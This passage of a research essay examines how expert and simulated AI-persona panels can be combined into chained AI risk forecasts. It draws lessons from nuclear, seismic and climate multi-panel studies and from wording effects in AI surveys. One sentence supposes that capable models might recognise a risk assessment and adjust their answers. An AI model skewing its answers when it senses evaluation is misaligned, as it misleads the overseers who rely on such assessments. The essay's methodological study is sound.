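Some of the simulated answers were also inconsistent. The personas' estimates occasionally implied that a more capable AI system would help attackers less. In two of the nine models, their estimates put total risk lower with current AI than with none. The researchers attributed this partly to the personas' reasoning that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the personas' ranges, which were much narrower than those in the historical estimates they were given. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

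*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated panels more thoroughly. In its panels, five personas give estimates and reasons, a language model summarises the arguments without attributing them, and the personas revise their answers. Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's nine models.

In some tests with known answers, the researchers hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the personas to estimate it from the scores and descriptions of other systems. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points on the three benchmarks, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the average of the other scores. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation with the true scores fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks, so the panels had evidently been using what the models knew about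 particular AI systems.

This is good evidence that simulated panels can estimate test scores, but weaker evidence that they can estimate the later steps of a risk forecast, where far less is known and there may be no similar cases to compare. The personas' ranges of plausible values contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human experts. On the pilot's five questions, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from group A by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Because the human groups disagreed, the panel's closeness to group A does not show that either was right. On the ransomware questions, the simulated panels again came close to the human experts on probabilities but differed more on quantities. In the third study, on melting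 ice sheets, both simulated panels expected about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise for 2050 with high warming, roughly half the human experts' median of 120.

### Five personas on one model

Giving personas different descriptions does not make them independent experts. On the ransomware questions in Lorenz and Fritz's study, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of persona. In the first round, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen one another's arguments, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points.

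If five estimates lie within half a point of one another and their average is wrong by five points, all five are wrong by about five points in the same direction. By the earlier formula, five personas whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to only 1.1 independent experts. Nobody has measured this correlation for the steps of an AI risk forecast, because the steps' true values are unknown, but the small differences between personas suggest that it is high.

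The pilot showed that human experts also converge when they exchange views, but they start further apart than the model panels. On one measure of spread for the ransomware questions, the human panel's score fell from 0.73 to 0.55, while the Claude Opus 4.1 panel's fell from 0.49 to 0.19. The GPT-5.1 panel's score started at 0.10.

A question about ransom payments shows how personas can share a mistake. The briefing gave a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay. On both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, four of the five personas started from 30 per cent of $550,000, or $165,000, which is the average over all victims. This counted the chance of payment twice, because a separate factor already covered it. Using models from two companies did not prevent the error, which a human panel mostly avoided. When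 Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median.

Changing the personas' professions also had little effect. In one test, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five different security specialists with five identical superforecasters. The average estimate changed by 3.0 percentage points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Claude Opus 4.1. A matched-panel design that gave each step of a chain to a different persona on the same model would therefore be close to a single-panel design.

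Using different models for different steps would offer more variety, and disagreement between models can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show up in a panel of personas. But models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text, so a common error in that text could affect every step.

### AI forecasters and superforecasters

Language models can be useful forecasters without personas, and the best ones have probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the standard forecasting test. People who build AI risk models disagree about how far to rely on such results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues that AI systems only have to match human forecasters to be valuable, because they could supply far more estimates at much lower cost. At the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues, some participants were wary of simulated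 experts, but there was also strong interest in whether they could replace scarce human ones. Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench has not yet covered the specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

ForecastBench's questions also differ in kind from those in a risk model. They are about whether events will happen, so the organisers can score the answers. A step in a risk model often requires an estimate of how frequently something would happen under assumed conditions, and Lorenz and Fritz point out that no single event can show whether such an estimate was right. Good scores on ForecastBench are encouraging, but they don't show how well AI systems estimate these frequencies.

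Jackson and colleagues also consider it circular to ask AI systems how dangerous AI systems are. A bias in the models could affect both the risk and the estimate of it, and more capable models might recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and adjust their answers. Policymakers might also give AI estimates less weight than those of human experts, even if the AI estimates are accurate. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining automated estimates with human oversight.

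AI forecasters could still help test the matched-panel idea. Lorenz and Fritz can let a persona remember its earlier answers or make it start afresh on each question. They describe this as a choice between coherence and independence. Researchers could run the same short chains of questions both ways, with one model or several, on events that will resolve within months. This would not require scarce specialists to commit a month, and it would show, at least for AI forecasters, whether separate answers lose more from mismatched assumptions than they gain from independence.

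## What happened in other fields that gave each step its own panel?

Engineers have given different steps of a risk forecast to different specialists since the 1980s, and climate economists now do something similar. Their projects show that separate panels can produce answers that fit together, though sometimes only after years of checking. The projects provide little evidence about accuracy, because the accidents and earthquakes they cover happen too rarely to test the forecasts.

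### Seven panels for a nuclear accident

In the late 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American power plants. The final report, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), is better known as NUREG-1150. It follows an accident through a chain of conditional steps:

annual risk = frequency of the first fault × P(damage to the plant | fault) × P(course of the accident | damage) × P(radioactive release | course) × average harm from that release

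The analysts calculated this product for every combination and added the results. There were about 20 states of damage, hundreds or thousands of possible courses and about 50 kinds of release, so the sum covered many more routes to harm than a single chain like Carlsmith's.

Analysts on the project staff and at national laboratories estimated most of the inputs. For the most uncertain and important ones, the NRC set up seven panels of three to ten experts from industry, universities, and its own staff and contractors.

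| Panel | One of its questions |
|---|---|
| Accident frequency | How likely are certain valves to fail? |
| Coolant pump seals | How often do the seals fail, and how large are the leaks? |
| Events inside the reactor vessel | How much hydrogen forms? |
| Loads on the containment building | How far does the pressure rise when the vessel breaks? |
| Molten fuel | Does it melt through the steel shell around the reactor? |
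| Strength of the containment building | At what pressure does the building fail? |
| Radioactive release | How much of the material escapes at each stage? |

Lorenz and Fritz describe the study as the work of several hundred experts, but the seven panels had at most 70 places between them.

Specialists in decision analysis first trained the experts to express their knowledge as probabilities, warned them about overconfidence, and gave them practice questions with known answers. The panels could add or drop questions, and each expert then had one to four months to prepare. The staff suggested ways to break each question into parts, but experts could choose their own parts and run their own calculations. Students in the 1975 experiment did worse with their own steps, but they did not have months to prepare.

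At a final meeting, the experts explained their methods to one another but did not share their numbers, because the NRC thought people might change their answers to conform. In a Delphi study, they would have seen the group's numbers. After the meeting, interviewers questioned nearly all of them one at a time. The analysts gave every expert on a panel equal weight, citing studies in which equal weighting had performed best.

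### How the nuclear panels fitted together

The NRC limited framing mismatch by defining each handover in terms of the information needed for the next stage. It explains that analysts put two accidents in the same group if they would have similar effects on the next part of the analysis. The definitions were also precise. In one type of reactor, core damage was defined as starting when the water level fell below the top of the fuel and nobody was about to restore it. In the other type, it started when the water was less than two feet above the bottom of the fuel.

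The panels on the containment building show that estimates from separate groups can be combined well when both groups use the same unit. One panel estimated the pressure that an accident would produce, and another estimated the pressure the building could withstand. Neither needed to understand the other's whole subject. If a computer drew 9 bar from the first panel's distribution and 8 bar from the second's, the building counted as failing in that run.

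The analysts combined the uncertainties using Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each distribution into equally likely slices and draws one value from each, so that a few hundred runs cover the whole range. Each run carried one value for each uncertain quantity through the entire chain, so a quantity that affected two stages had the same value in both. The method also allows correlations between quantities, but someone has to specify them.

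While some panels were still preparing their answers, the staff briefed them on other panels' results. This gave them the latest information, in line with the theory of coherent multi-panel models, but it could also have passed one panel's mistake on to the next.

The NRC ran out of time to analyse the uncertainty in the last stage, the harm outside the plant. It allowed for changes in the weather, but otherwise used the same figures in every run for the consequences of a given release. The published ranges therefore leave out some of the uncertainty, however carefully the seven panels did their work.

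Nobody has been able to check the final estimates against outcomes. At the Surry plant in Virginia, the estimated frequency of core damage from faults inside the plant was about 4 in 100,000 per year, or one accident in roughly 25,000 years. Criticism of the first draft led to substantial changes, and two groups of reviewers were generally positive about the second. The NRC advised caution about any risk below about one in ten million per year, because events it had not studied might matter more.

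### From the power plant to the population

In the 1990s the European Commission and the NRC jointly studied the stage that NUREG-1150 had left out. They used separate panels for the spread of radioactive material through the air, its deposition on the ground, its movement through the food chain, the doses people would receive, and the early and late health effects. The panels answered 1,920 questions in total.

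The experts estimated things that someone could measure, at least in principle, such as the concentration of a substance at a given distance downwind in specified weather. They did not estimate the parameters of the computer models that would use their answers, because those parameters might mean nothing to an expert who preferred another model. The researchers later worked backwards to find parameter values that would reproduce the experts' answers, a technique called probabilistic inversion.

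They also had a simple way to ask about dependence. They asked an expert who had given medians for two quantities to suppose that the first turned out to be above its median, and to estimate the chance that the second would be too. An answer of 50 per cent means that the two are unrelated, while 90 per cent means that they are closely linked. AI forecasters could similarly ask a panel on misuse to suppose that AI capabilities exceed their median forecast, and to estimate the chance that the number of attacks would also exceed its median forecast. The answers would cover only the links that the experts know about.

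### Three steps to an earthquake forecast

From 2000 to 2004, the operators of Switzerland's nuclear plants paid for PEGASOS, a study of how strongly earthquakes might shake the ground at four sites. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues, 2004) describes its fairly pure matched-panel design. Four teams of three experts estimated where earthquakes would occur, how often and how large. Five other experts estimated how strongly a given earthquake would shake solid rock at a given distance. Four more estimated how much the soil at each site would amplify that shaking. Within each step, every team or expert had equal weight.

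The second and third panels needed to agree on what "rock" meant. Earthquake waves travel faster through harder rock, and the formulas available to the second panel assumed speeds from 500 to 2,800 metres per second. PEGASOS fixed the speed at 2,000 and adjusted the formulas to match. Abrahamson and colleagues point out that the choice of speed is not critical, provided both panels use the same one. An invented example shows why:

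| Rock assumed by the ground-motion panel | Rock assumed by the soil panel | Shaking on rock | Amplification by soil | Shaking at the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard | 0.20 g | 1.5 | 0.30 g |
| Softer | Softer | 0.25 g | 1.2 | 0.30 g |
| Softer | Hard | 0.25 g | 1.5 | 0.375 g |

In the last row each panel has answered its own question correctly, but the result is 25 per cent too high.

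The panels shared a definition but still counted the same uncertainty twice. The ground-motion formulas came from recordings at many places, so their spread included differences in soil between sites. The soil panel then added its own soil uncertainty. Suppose the natural log of the shaking has a standard deviation of 0.5 from the earthquakes and 0.4 from the soil. The combined standard deviation should be √(0.25 + 0.16), or 0.64. If both panels include the soil, it becomes 0.75, and the typical error rises from a factor of 1.9 to 2.1.

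The Swiss nuclear safety inspectorate, now called ENSI, suspected that the range of results was too wide for this kind of reason. Looking back on its earlier review, ENSI (2015) attributed the excess mainly to asking separate panels about rock and soil. A matched-panel design can therefore make a forecast look too uncertain, or too certain if it ignores correlated errors.

### Repairing the handovers

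The operators paid for a second project, which ran from 2008 to 2013 and involved 25 main experts. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) reports a series of workshops on the handovers between panels. People had to look for mismatches before they could tell that some were harmless.

| Mismatch | What the project did |
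|---|---|
| The source panel classified faults by their slope, the ground-motion panel by the direction of slip. | It compared the two systems and found them consistent. |
| The source panel included earthquakes up to 500 km away, but the original ground-motion models stopped at 250 km. | It noted that the models should reach 500 km, though the effect was small. |
| The ground-motion and soil panels both counted differences between soils. | The ground-motion panel removed differences between sites from its own figures. |
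| At the Gösgen plant, both panels' models could include the damping of waves in deep rock. | It set this damping to zero in the soil panel's model. |
| At Gösgen, one calculation still counted some amplification by deep rock twice. | It accepted a slightly cautious result. |

The panels also had to react to one another's revisions. When the ground-motion panel changed its view of how rock absorbs rapid vibrations, analysts had to recalculate the soil panel's amplification factors. The project also replaced its single definition of rock with a separate one for each site. This described the sites better but made the new results for rock hard to compare with the old ones.

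At high frequencies, the range of plausible shaking at the surface narrowed from a factor of about 6 to about 3, partly because of better handovers and partly because the ground-motion panel had formulas that suited Switzerland better. The soil panel's own uncertainty increased because different kinds of new measurements gave conflicting results.

Renault and colleagues also report that the experts' individual uncertainty contributed more to the total uncertainty than disagreement between them did. They take this as a sign that each expert had seriously considered the views of the wider field. ENSI's reviewers, however, found that the ground-motion and soil experts mostly defended their own views in workshops and seemed hesitant to represent anyone else's.

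### One weak panel

ENSI rejected the second project's final results because of the source panel. The organisers had expected only minor changes to the first step, so they finished consulting the source experts in 2011. In May 2013 it became clear that the changes had considerably reduced the estimated hazard, but the experts no longer had an opportunity to check or revise their work.

ENSI also thought these experts had not been very engaged in the workshops with the ground-motion panel. It asked for a check that both panels measured earthquake size consistently, but the project did not provide one. The handover between the ground-motion and soil panels went better, partly because one expert belonged to both and could notice problems in either panel's work.

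The separate steps did make the forecast easier to repair. ENSI judged the work on ground motion and soil good enough to keep, and combined it with a source model from the Swiss Seismological Service. According to ENSI's later summary, *PEGASOS*, the combined model gave a higher hazard than either the project's model or the Seismological Service's. Similarly, a chain that mixed two superforecaster groups' estimates for Carlsmith's steps gave a total above both originals. In May 2016 ENSI ordered the plants to use the higher figures and gave them until 2020 to complete new safety analyses.

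ENSI objected to how the source panel had worked and to technical weaknesses in its model. No earthquake had shown that the panel was wrong. The project had calculated hazards with annual probabilities as low as one in ten million, and no record of Swiss earthquakes is long enough to test those. Some parts of the project were easier to check. For example, researchers compared possible ground-motion formulas with records of how strongly past earthquakes had affected people and buildings in Switzerland, and the experts could use the comparison when choosing weights.

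### Ten thousand shared scenarios

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US government used to average the results of three models, each with its own treatment of the climate and the economy. In *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), the US National Academies recommended a single framework with four modules. The first projects population, economic growth and emissions, the second projects the climate, the third estimates the damage, and the fourth discounts future damage to a present value. Specialists could then improve one module without rebuilding the rest.

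Rennert and colleagues followed this plan in *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂* (2022). They used a statistical model for population and separate expert surveys for economic growth and emissions. The emissions experts also said how their forecasts would change if the economy grew faster or slower, which linked their answers to the growth panel's.

The researchers then drew 10,000 scenarios, each with its own path for population, income and emissions until 2300. For each scenario, the climate module calculates the warming from that scenario's emissions, the damage module estimates the harm that warming does to that scenario's people and incomes, and the discounting module uses that scenario's growth. The researchers average the results only at the end. The specialists who build the climate module don't need to know how growth and emissions are related, because every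 scenario already contains that relationship.

Averaging each module separately could give a very different answer. Suppose there are two equally likely futures:

| Economic growth | Damage from one tonne in 2100 | Present value of $1 in 2100 | Present value of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $600 | $0.10 | $60 |
| Low | $100 | $0.40 | $40 |
| Average | $350 | $0.25 | $50 |

The correct average is $50. Multiplying the average damage by the average discount factor gives $87.50, because it combines a rich world's losses with a poorer world's discounting. Ignoring the shared scenario makes the forecast too high here, whereas it made the forecast too low in the earlier example with slow and fast AI progress.

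The method accounts for dependence between steps only where someone has put it into the scenarios, and only from earlier steps to later ones. In this model, a world that suffers severe climate damage does not emit less as a result. An AI risk chain would need that kind of feedback if an early disaster led governments to slow the development of more capable systems.

At a near-term discount rate of 2 per cent, the central estimate was $185 per tonne, with a 90 per cent range from $44 to $413. At 3 per cent, the central estimate was $80. The choice of discount rate is partly ethical, so here too one step depends on values that no panel of scientists can settle.

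The US Environmental Protection Agency later used the same scenarios and climate model with three different damage modules, which is a crossed design for the damage step. At a 2 per cent discount rate, the modules put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $190, $190 and $200. The close agreement is reassuring, but it could also reflect an error that all three modules share, because nobody can observe the total damage from one tonne.

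### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to test experts on questions from their own field before relying on their other answers. The researchers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, each expert gives a median and a range that they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

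The true values should then fall into four groups. About 5 per cent should be below the range, 45 per cent between its lower end and the median, 45 per cent between the median and the upper end, and 5 per cent above the range. If the actual shares are s₁ to s₄ and the expected shares are p₁ to p₄, the difference between them is:

D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

With N questions, a perfectly calibrated expert's value of 2ND approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Three invented experts, each with 20 questions, show how sharply the score falls:

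| Expert | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.27 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen threshold gets no weight. Expert C's ranges contained half of the true values, which is common among people who have not been trained to give ranges. If B and C had equal information scores, B would still count about 1,900 times as much as C. In practice, a few experts often determine the panel's answer.

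*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested the method on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Colson and Cooke weighted experts by their performance on 80 per cent of each study's test questions, then compared the weighted forecasts with equal-weight ones on the remaining 20 per cent. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good.

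Colson and Cooke's measure multiplies calibration by informativeness, and performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting because its ranges were much narrower. It was somewhat less well calibrated on the questions held back, so someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Robert Clemen had earlier tested a smaller set of studies by leaving out one question at a time, and he questioned whether the advantage would hold on new questions. Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights. Even the larger comparison covers only test questions. The questions that experts are recruited to answer usually have no known answers, so the method relies on the same things making people good at both kinds of question.

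### Could test questions choose an AI panel?

Cooke's method weights individuals, but researchers could also use it to choose between professions. They could pool AI researchers and superforecasters, give them all the same test questions, and use the scores to choose who answers the step.

This seems feasible for a capability step. Forecasters could give ranges for benchmark scores or the length of tasks AI will complete, with the answers known in a few months. But the calibration score treats every question as independent, and the benchmark results in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were not independent. If progress is unexpectedly fast, a forecaster may miss ten answers for a single reason and lose almost all their weight. A fairer test would mix questions on capabilities with questions on costs, regulation and how widely people use AI, and include periods of slow progress.

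Suitable questions are hard to think of for the later steps. A political scientist could give ranges for how quickly governments responded to past industrial accidents, but a good score would be only weak evidence about whether humanity could recover control from AI. Short-run accuracy in the tournament was barely correlated with views of 2100, so performance weights would probably not have changed the tournament's long-run forecasts much.

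### What AI risk lacks

The nuclear and earthquake panels could work separately because they could exchange physical quantities. The engineers who estimated the strength of a containment building needed to know the pressure, but mostly did not need to know which expert had forecast it or what kind of accident that expert had in mind. Climate modules similarly exchange figures for tonnes of carbon dioxide and degrees of warming.

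AI capability has no comparable unit. SaferAI's models, which borrow their general approach from nuclear safety, represent capability by the hardest test task that an AI system can solve, and experts disagreed widely about what that meant for a real attack. At Carlsmith's fifth step, a panel would need to know much more about the AI systems than a test score, including their goals, how many copies exist and which institutions depend on them, and a short list of numbers probably couldn't convey all of that.

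The other fields also had reasonably settled models of what causes what. Swiss experts disagreed about how strongly an earthquake would shake the rock, but they agreed that the waves passed through the rock before reaching the soil. Critics of Carlsmith's argument, however, disagree about what the steps should be.

Unlike faults in the Earth's crust, companies, governments and attackers might react to a published forecast, and AI systems could eventually do so too. The answer to a later step can therefore depend on what people learn from an earlier one. Nuclear engineers faced a mild version of this problem when they had to estimate whether plant operators would improvise a way to stop an accident. They gave that question to the panel on accident frequency as one of many. In an AI risk forecast, however, how people respond affects almost every step.

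## Do different panels understand a question in the same way?

Without a shared unit of AI capability, one panel has to describe a capability to the next in a sentence, such as "AI can guide a novice through making a pathogen", which people can read in several ways. Surveys of AI researchers suggest that this problem is serious even within one profession, as their forecasts have differed by decades between questions that were only a few words apart.

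### Four ways a handover can fail

Two panels may use the same term with different thresholds. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses the initials HLMI for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, uses the same initials for machines that do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A chain that took the arrival date from the 2019 survey and the consequences from an AI Impacts survey would combine answers about two different kinds of machine.

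Panels can also assume different time horizons. After the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median was 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200, while the experts' was 6 per cent by 2100 and 7 per cent by 2200. If a chain needs the figure for 2100 but the panel answers for 2200, the result will be three times what it should be with superforecasters and about a sixth too high with experts.

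Panels can also make different assumptions about policy. Saeri and colleagues defined business as usual as organisations and governments continuing their existing practices but adding no new measures against AI risks. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports LEAP's forecasts from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If a capability panel allows for such restrictions and a harm panel assumes business as usual, the chain combines forecasts based on conflicting assumptions about whether governments will intervene.

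The hardest failure to notice is when two panels imagine very different worlds in which the earlier step came true. This can happen even if they agree on the threshold, the date and the policy.

### What else is true if the capability arrives

Suppose a panel has to estimate the chance of an attack, given that a dangerous AI capability is publicly available by 2030. The capability would have arrived for reasons, and its arrival is evidence about them, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm. The easy approach, adding the capability to today's world and changing nothing else, answers the wrong question because it ignores that evidence. It is like pushing the barometer's needle down by hand, which doesn't make a storm more likely.

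In an invented example, governments are equally likely to restrict AI releases or not. The capability has a 70 per cent chance of becoming available without restrictions and a 10 per cent chance with them, which makes 40 per cent overall. If the capability is available, the chance of an attack is 10 per cent without restrictions and 2 per cent with them, because governments that restrict releases also tend to guard against attacks in other ways.

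Worlds without restrictions account for 35 of the 40 percentage points. Someone who learns that the capability is available should therefore raise their probability that there are no restrictions from 50 to 87.5 per cent. The right answer for the attack step is then 0.875 × 10 + 0.125 × 2, or 9 per cent.

| How the panel treats policy | Chance of an attack, given the capability | Product with 40% |
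|---|---|---|
| Assumes that there are no restrictions | 10% | 4.0% |
| Adds the capability to today's world | 6% | 2.4% |
| Works out what the capability implies about policy | 9% | 3.6% |

The panel would have to rethink more than policy. If the capability has arrived, AI has probably advanced quickly in other ways too, some of which help attackers and some of which help defenders. The panel should also give more weight to members who had expected the capability. In an earlier example, doing so raised the answer for one step from 30 to 40 per cent.

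Some of this evidence points towards less danger. If a capability doesn't arrive until 2045, the world may have learned from smaller incidents by then. Some of LEAP's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

When LEAP's experts imagined faster AI progress, they may have barely changed their estimates of catastrophic risk from causes other than AI. Assuming rapid progress by 2030, the median expert gave a 15 per cent chance that some catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10 per cent chance of one caused by AI. That leaves about 5 points for all other causes. Assuming slow progress, the figure for AI was 2 per cent, and the typical expert attributed roughly 30 per cent of the total risk to AI, which again leaves about 5 points for the rest. The calculation is crude because it mixes medians, but the result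 is surprising, since one would expect machines that match or surpass the best humans to make nuclear war or pandemics either more or less likely.

Another possible explanation is that some experts may have counted a nuclear war that AI helped to start as an AI catastrophe. They wrote that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, though other experts rejected this view. If one panel forecast nuclear risk and another forecast AI risk, they would have to agree on which panel counts a nuclear war that AI helped to start. Otherwise, both might count it.

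The name of the condition can also change the forecast. In the survey after the tournament, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6 per cent if AGI arrives by 2070, but 3 per cent if "transformative AI" does. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output is more than 15 per cent above its previous record. Superforecasters gave 1 per cent in both cases. Only 23 experts answered, but a chain could easily run into this problem if economists forecast the growth and AI researchers forecast the danger from AGI.

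### Wording effects among AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked researchers in two ways when machines will outperform people at everything. Some forecast when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached 50 per cent. The figures for 2016 come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the later survey reports.

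| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI has advanced so much since 2023 that the dates are now mainly of historical interest. The gap matters more here, because it appeared in three surveys and cannot come from a difference between professions. For comparison, in 2023 researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to master all tasks 11 years earlier than other researchers did.

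*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, offers several explanations without choosing one. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps thinking about particular jobs made automation seem harder. Some people may also have forecast when firms would adopt the machines, although both versions told them to consider only feasibility.

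The same survey asked for forecasts in two formats. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of happening. The rest gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For all tasks, the combined forecast reached 50 per cent after 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second.

The researchers also tried three questions about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and each respondent saw only one of them.

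| Cause | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, as support theory would predict for a more specific description. In a matched-panel design, the loss-of-control panel would probably get the specific wording and the general AI risk panel the broad one, which might make the loss-of-control specialists seem more worried than they are.

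Respondents can also answer a different question from the one they were asked. LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. Its first report presented the average expert's answer for "rapid", 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid progress. titotal pointed out in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* that a forecast share of votes is not a probability.

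Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent if it does not. The best answer is the weighted average, 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 per cent, if the institute scores answers by squared error, but 20 per cent if it uses absolute error. Few people will have worked this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question. The institute corrected its report but defended asking about votes, saying that it can score those answers in 2030.

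### Percentages and odds

Wording effects can be far larger when the probabilities are small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in odds (Bouchard, 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*).

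However, the institute also showed the people who answered in odds examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, so nobody knows how much of the effect came from the format. The examples may have lowered answers, and a scale from 0 to 100 may have raised them.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may misread odds, taking 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. It suggests giving a statistic in several formats and expressing probabilities below 1 per cent as frequencies out of a fixed total. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes tiny probabilities as unstable, since people usually treat them as zero but exaggerate them when asked to think about the possibility.

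An effect a thousand times smaller on experts and superforecasters would still change their answers by a factor of 750. Until someone tests the effect on these groups, every panel in a chain should at least answer in the same format.

### The list of options

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people assign probabilities too close to an even split between whatever options the question lists. They call this partition dependence. They attribute it to people starting with the same probability for every option, then adjusting too little for what they know.

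*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such answers as a mixture of the even split and the person's actual assessment. With n options and a weight of w on the even split:

answer = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × assessment

Suppose that w is 0.3 and that someone thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent. If the only options are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", they will answer 18.5 per cent. If catastrophe is one of five levels of harm, they will answer 9.5 per cent, and if it is one of ten, 6.5 per cent.

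The wording of a question can suggest a list of options without giving one. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two options, and "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. In experiments, people's probability estimates leaned towards one half with the first wording and one seventh with the second. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated this research and found support for the effect, though the effect depended more on context than expected.

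Saeri and colleagues' survey had five levels of harm, so an even split would have put 20 per cent on catastrophe. If w, the weight on that even split, were 0.3, someone who thought a catastrophe impossible would still answer 6 per cent. The finding that all 24 risks have at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe could therefore be partly due to the number of levels offered. Nobody has measured w for these experts, and it may be much smaller than 0.3.

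A matched chain can mislead if its panels work from different lists of outcomes. If one panel considers two outcomes and another considers five, the first panel's answers will lean towards 50 per cent and the second's towards 20 per cent, and readers may mistake this gap for a difference in expertise.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Definitions of an AI catastrophe differ enormously, and so do the forecasts.

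| Survey | What counts | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | – | 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion of losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | 21.5% | – |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 0.35% | 5% |
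| LEAP, 2026 | The same, given slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% |
| LEAP, 2026 | The same, given rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% |

All the figures are experts' forecasts. Saeri and colleagues' figure is an average and covers only one risk, dangerous capabilities, under business as usual. The others are medians.

The two LEAP definitions give the cleanest comparison, because the same panel answered in the same weeks. For 2050, the panel judged the smaller event 12 to 62 times as likely as the larger one, depending on the pace of progress. A reader who saw the numbers without the definitions might take the experts for alarmists on one question and sceptics on the other.

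A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so the tournament's threshold is over 800 times Saeri and colleagues' threshold for deaths. Their financial threshold is less severe still, because it can be met without any deaths. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, which would come to more than $100 billion over five years. A participant who added up several years of AI-assisted fraud could reasonably expect the losses to count as a "catastrophe".

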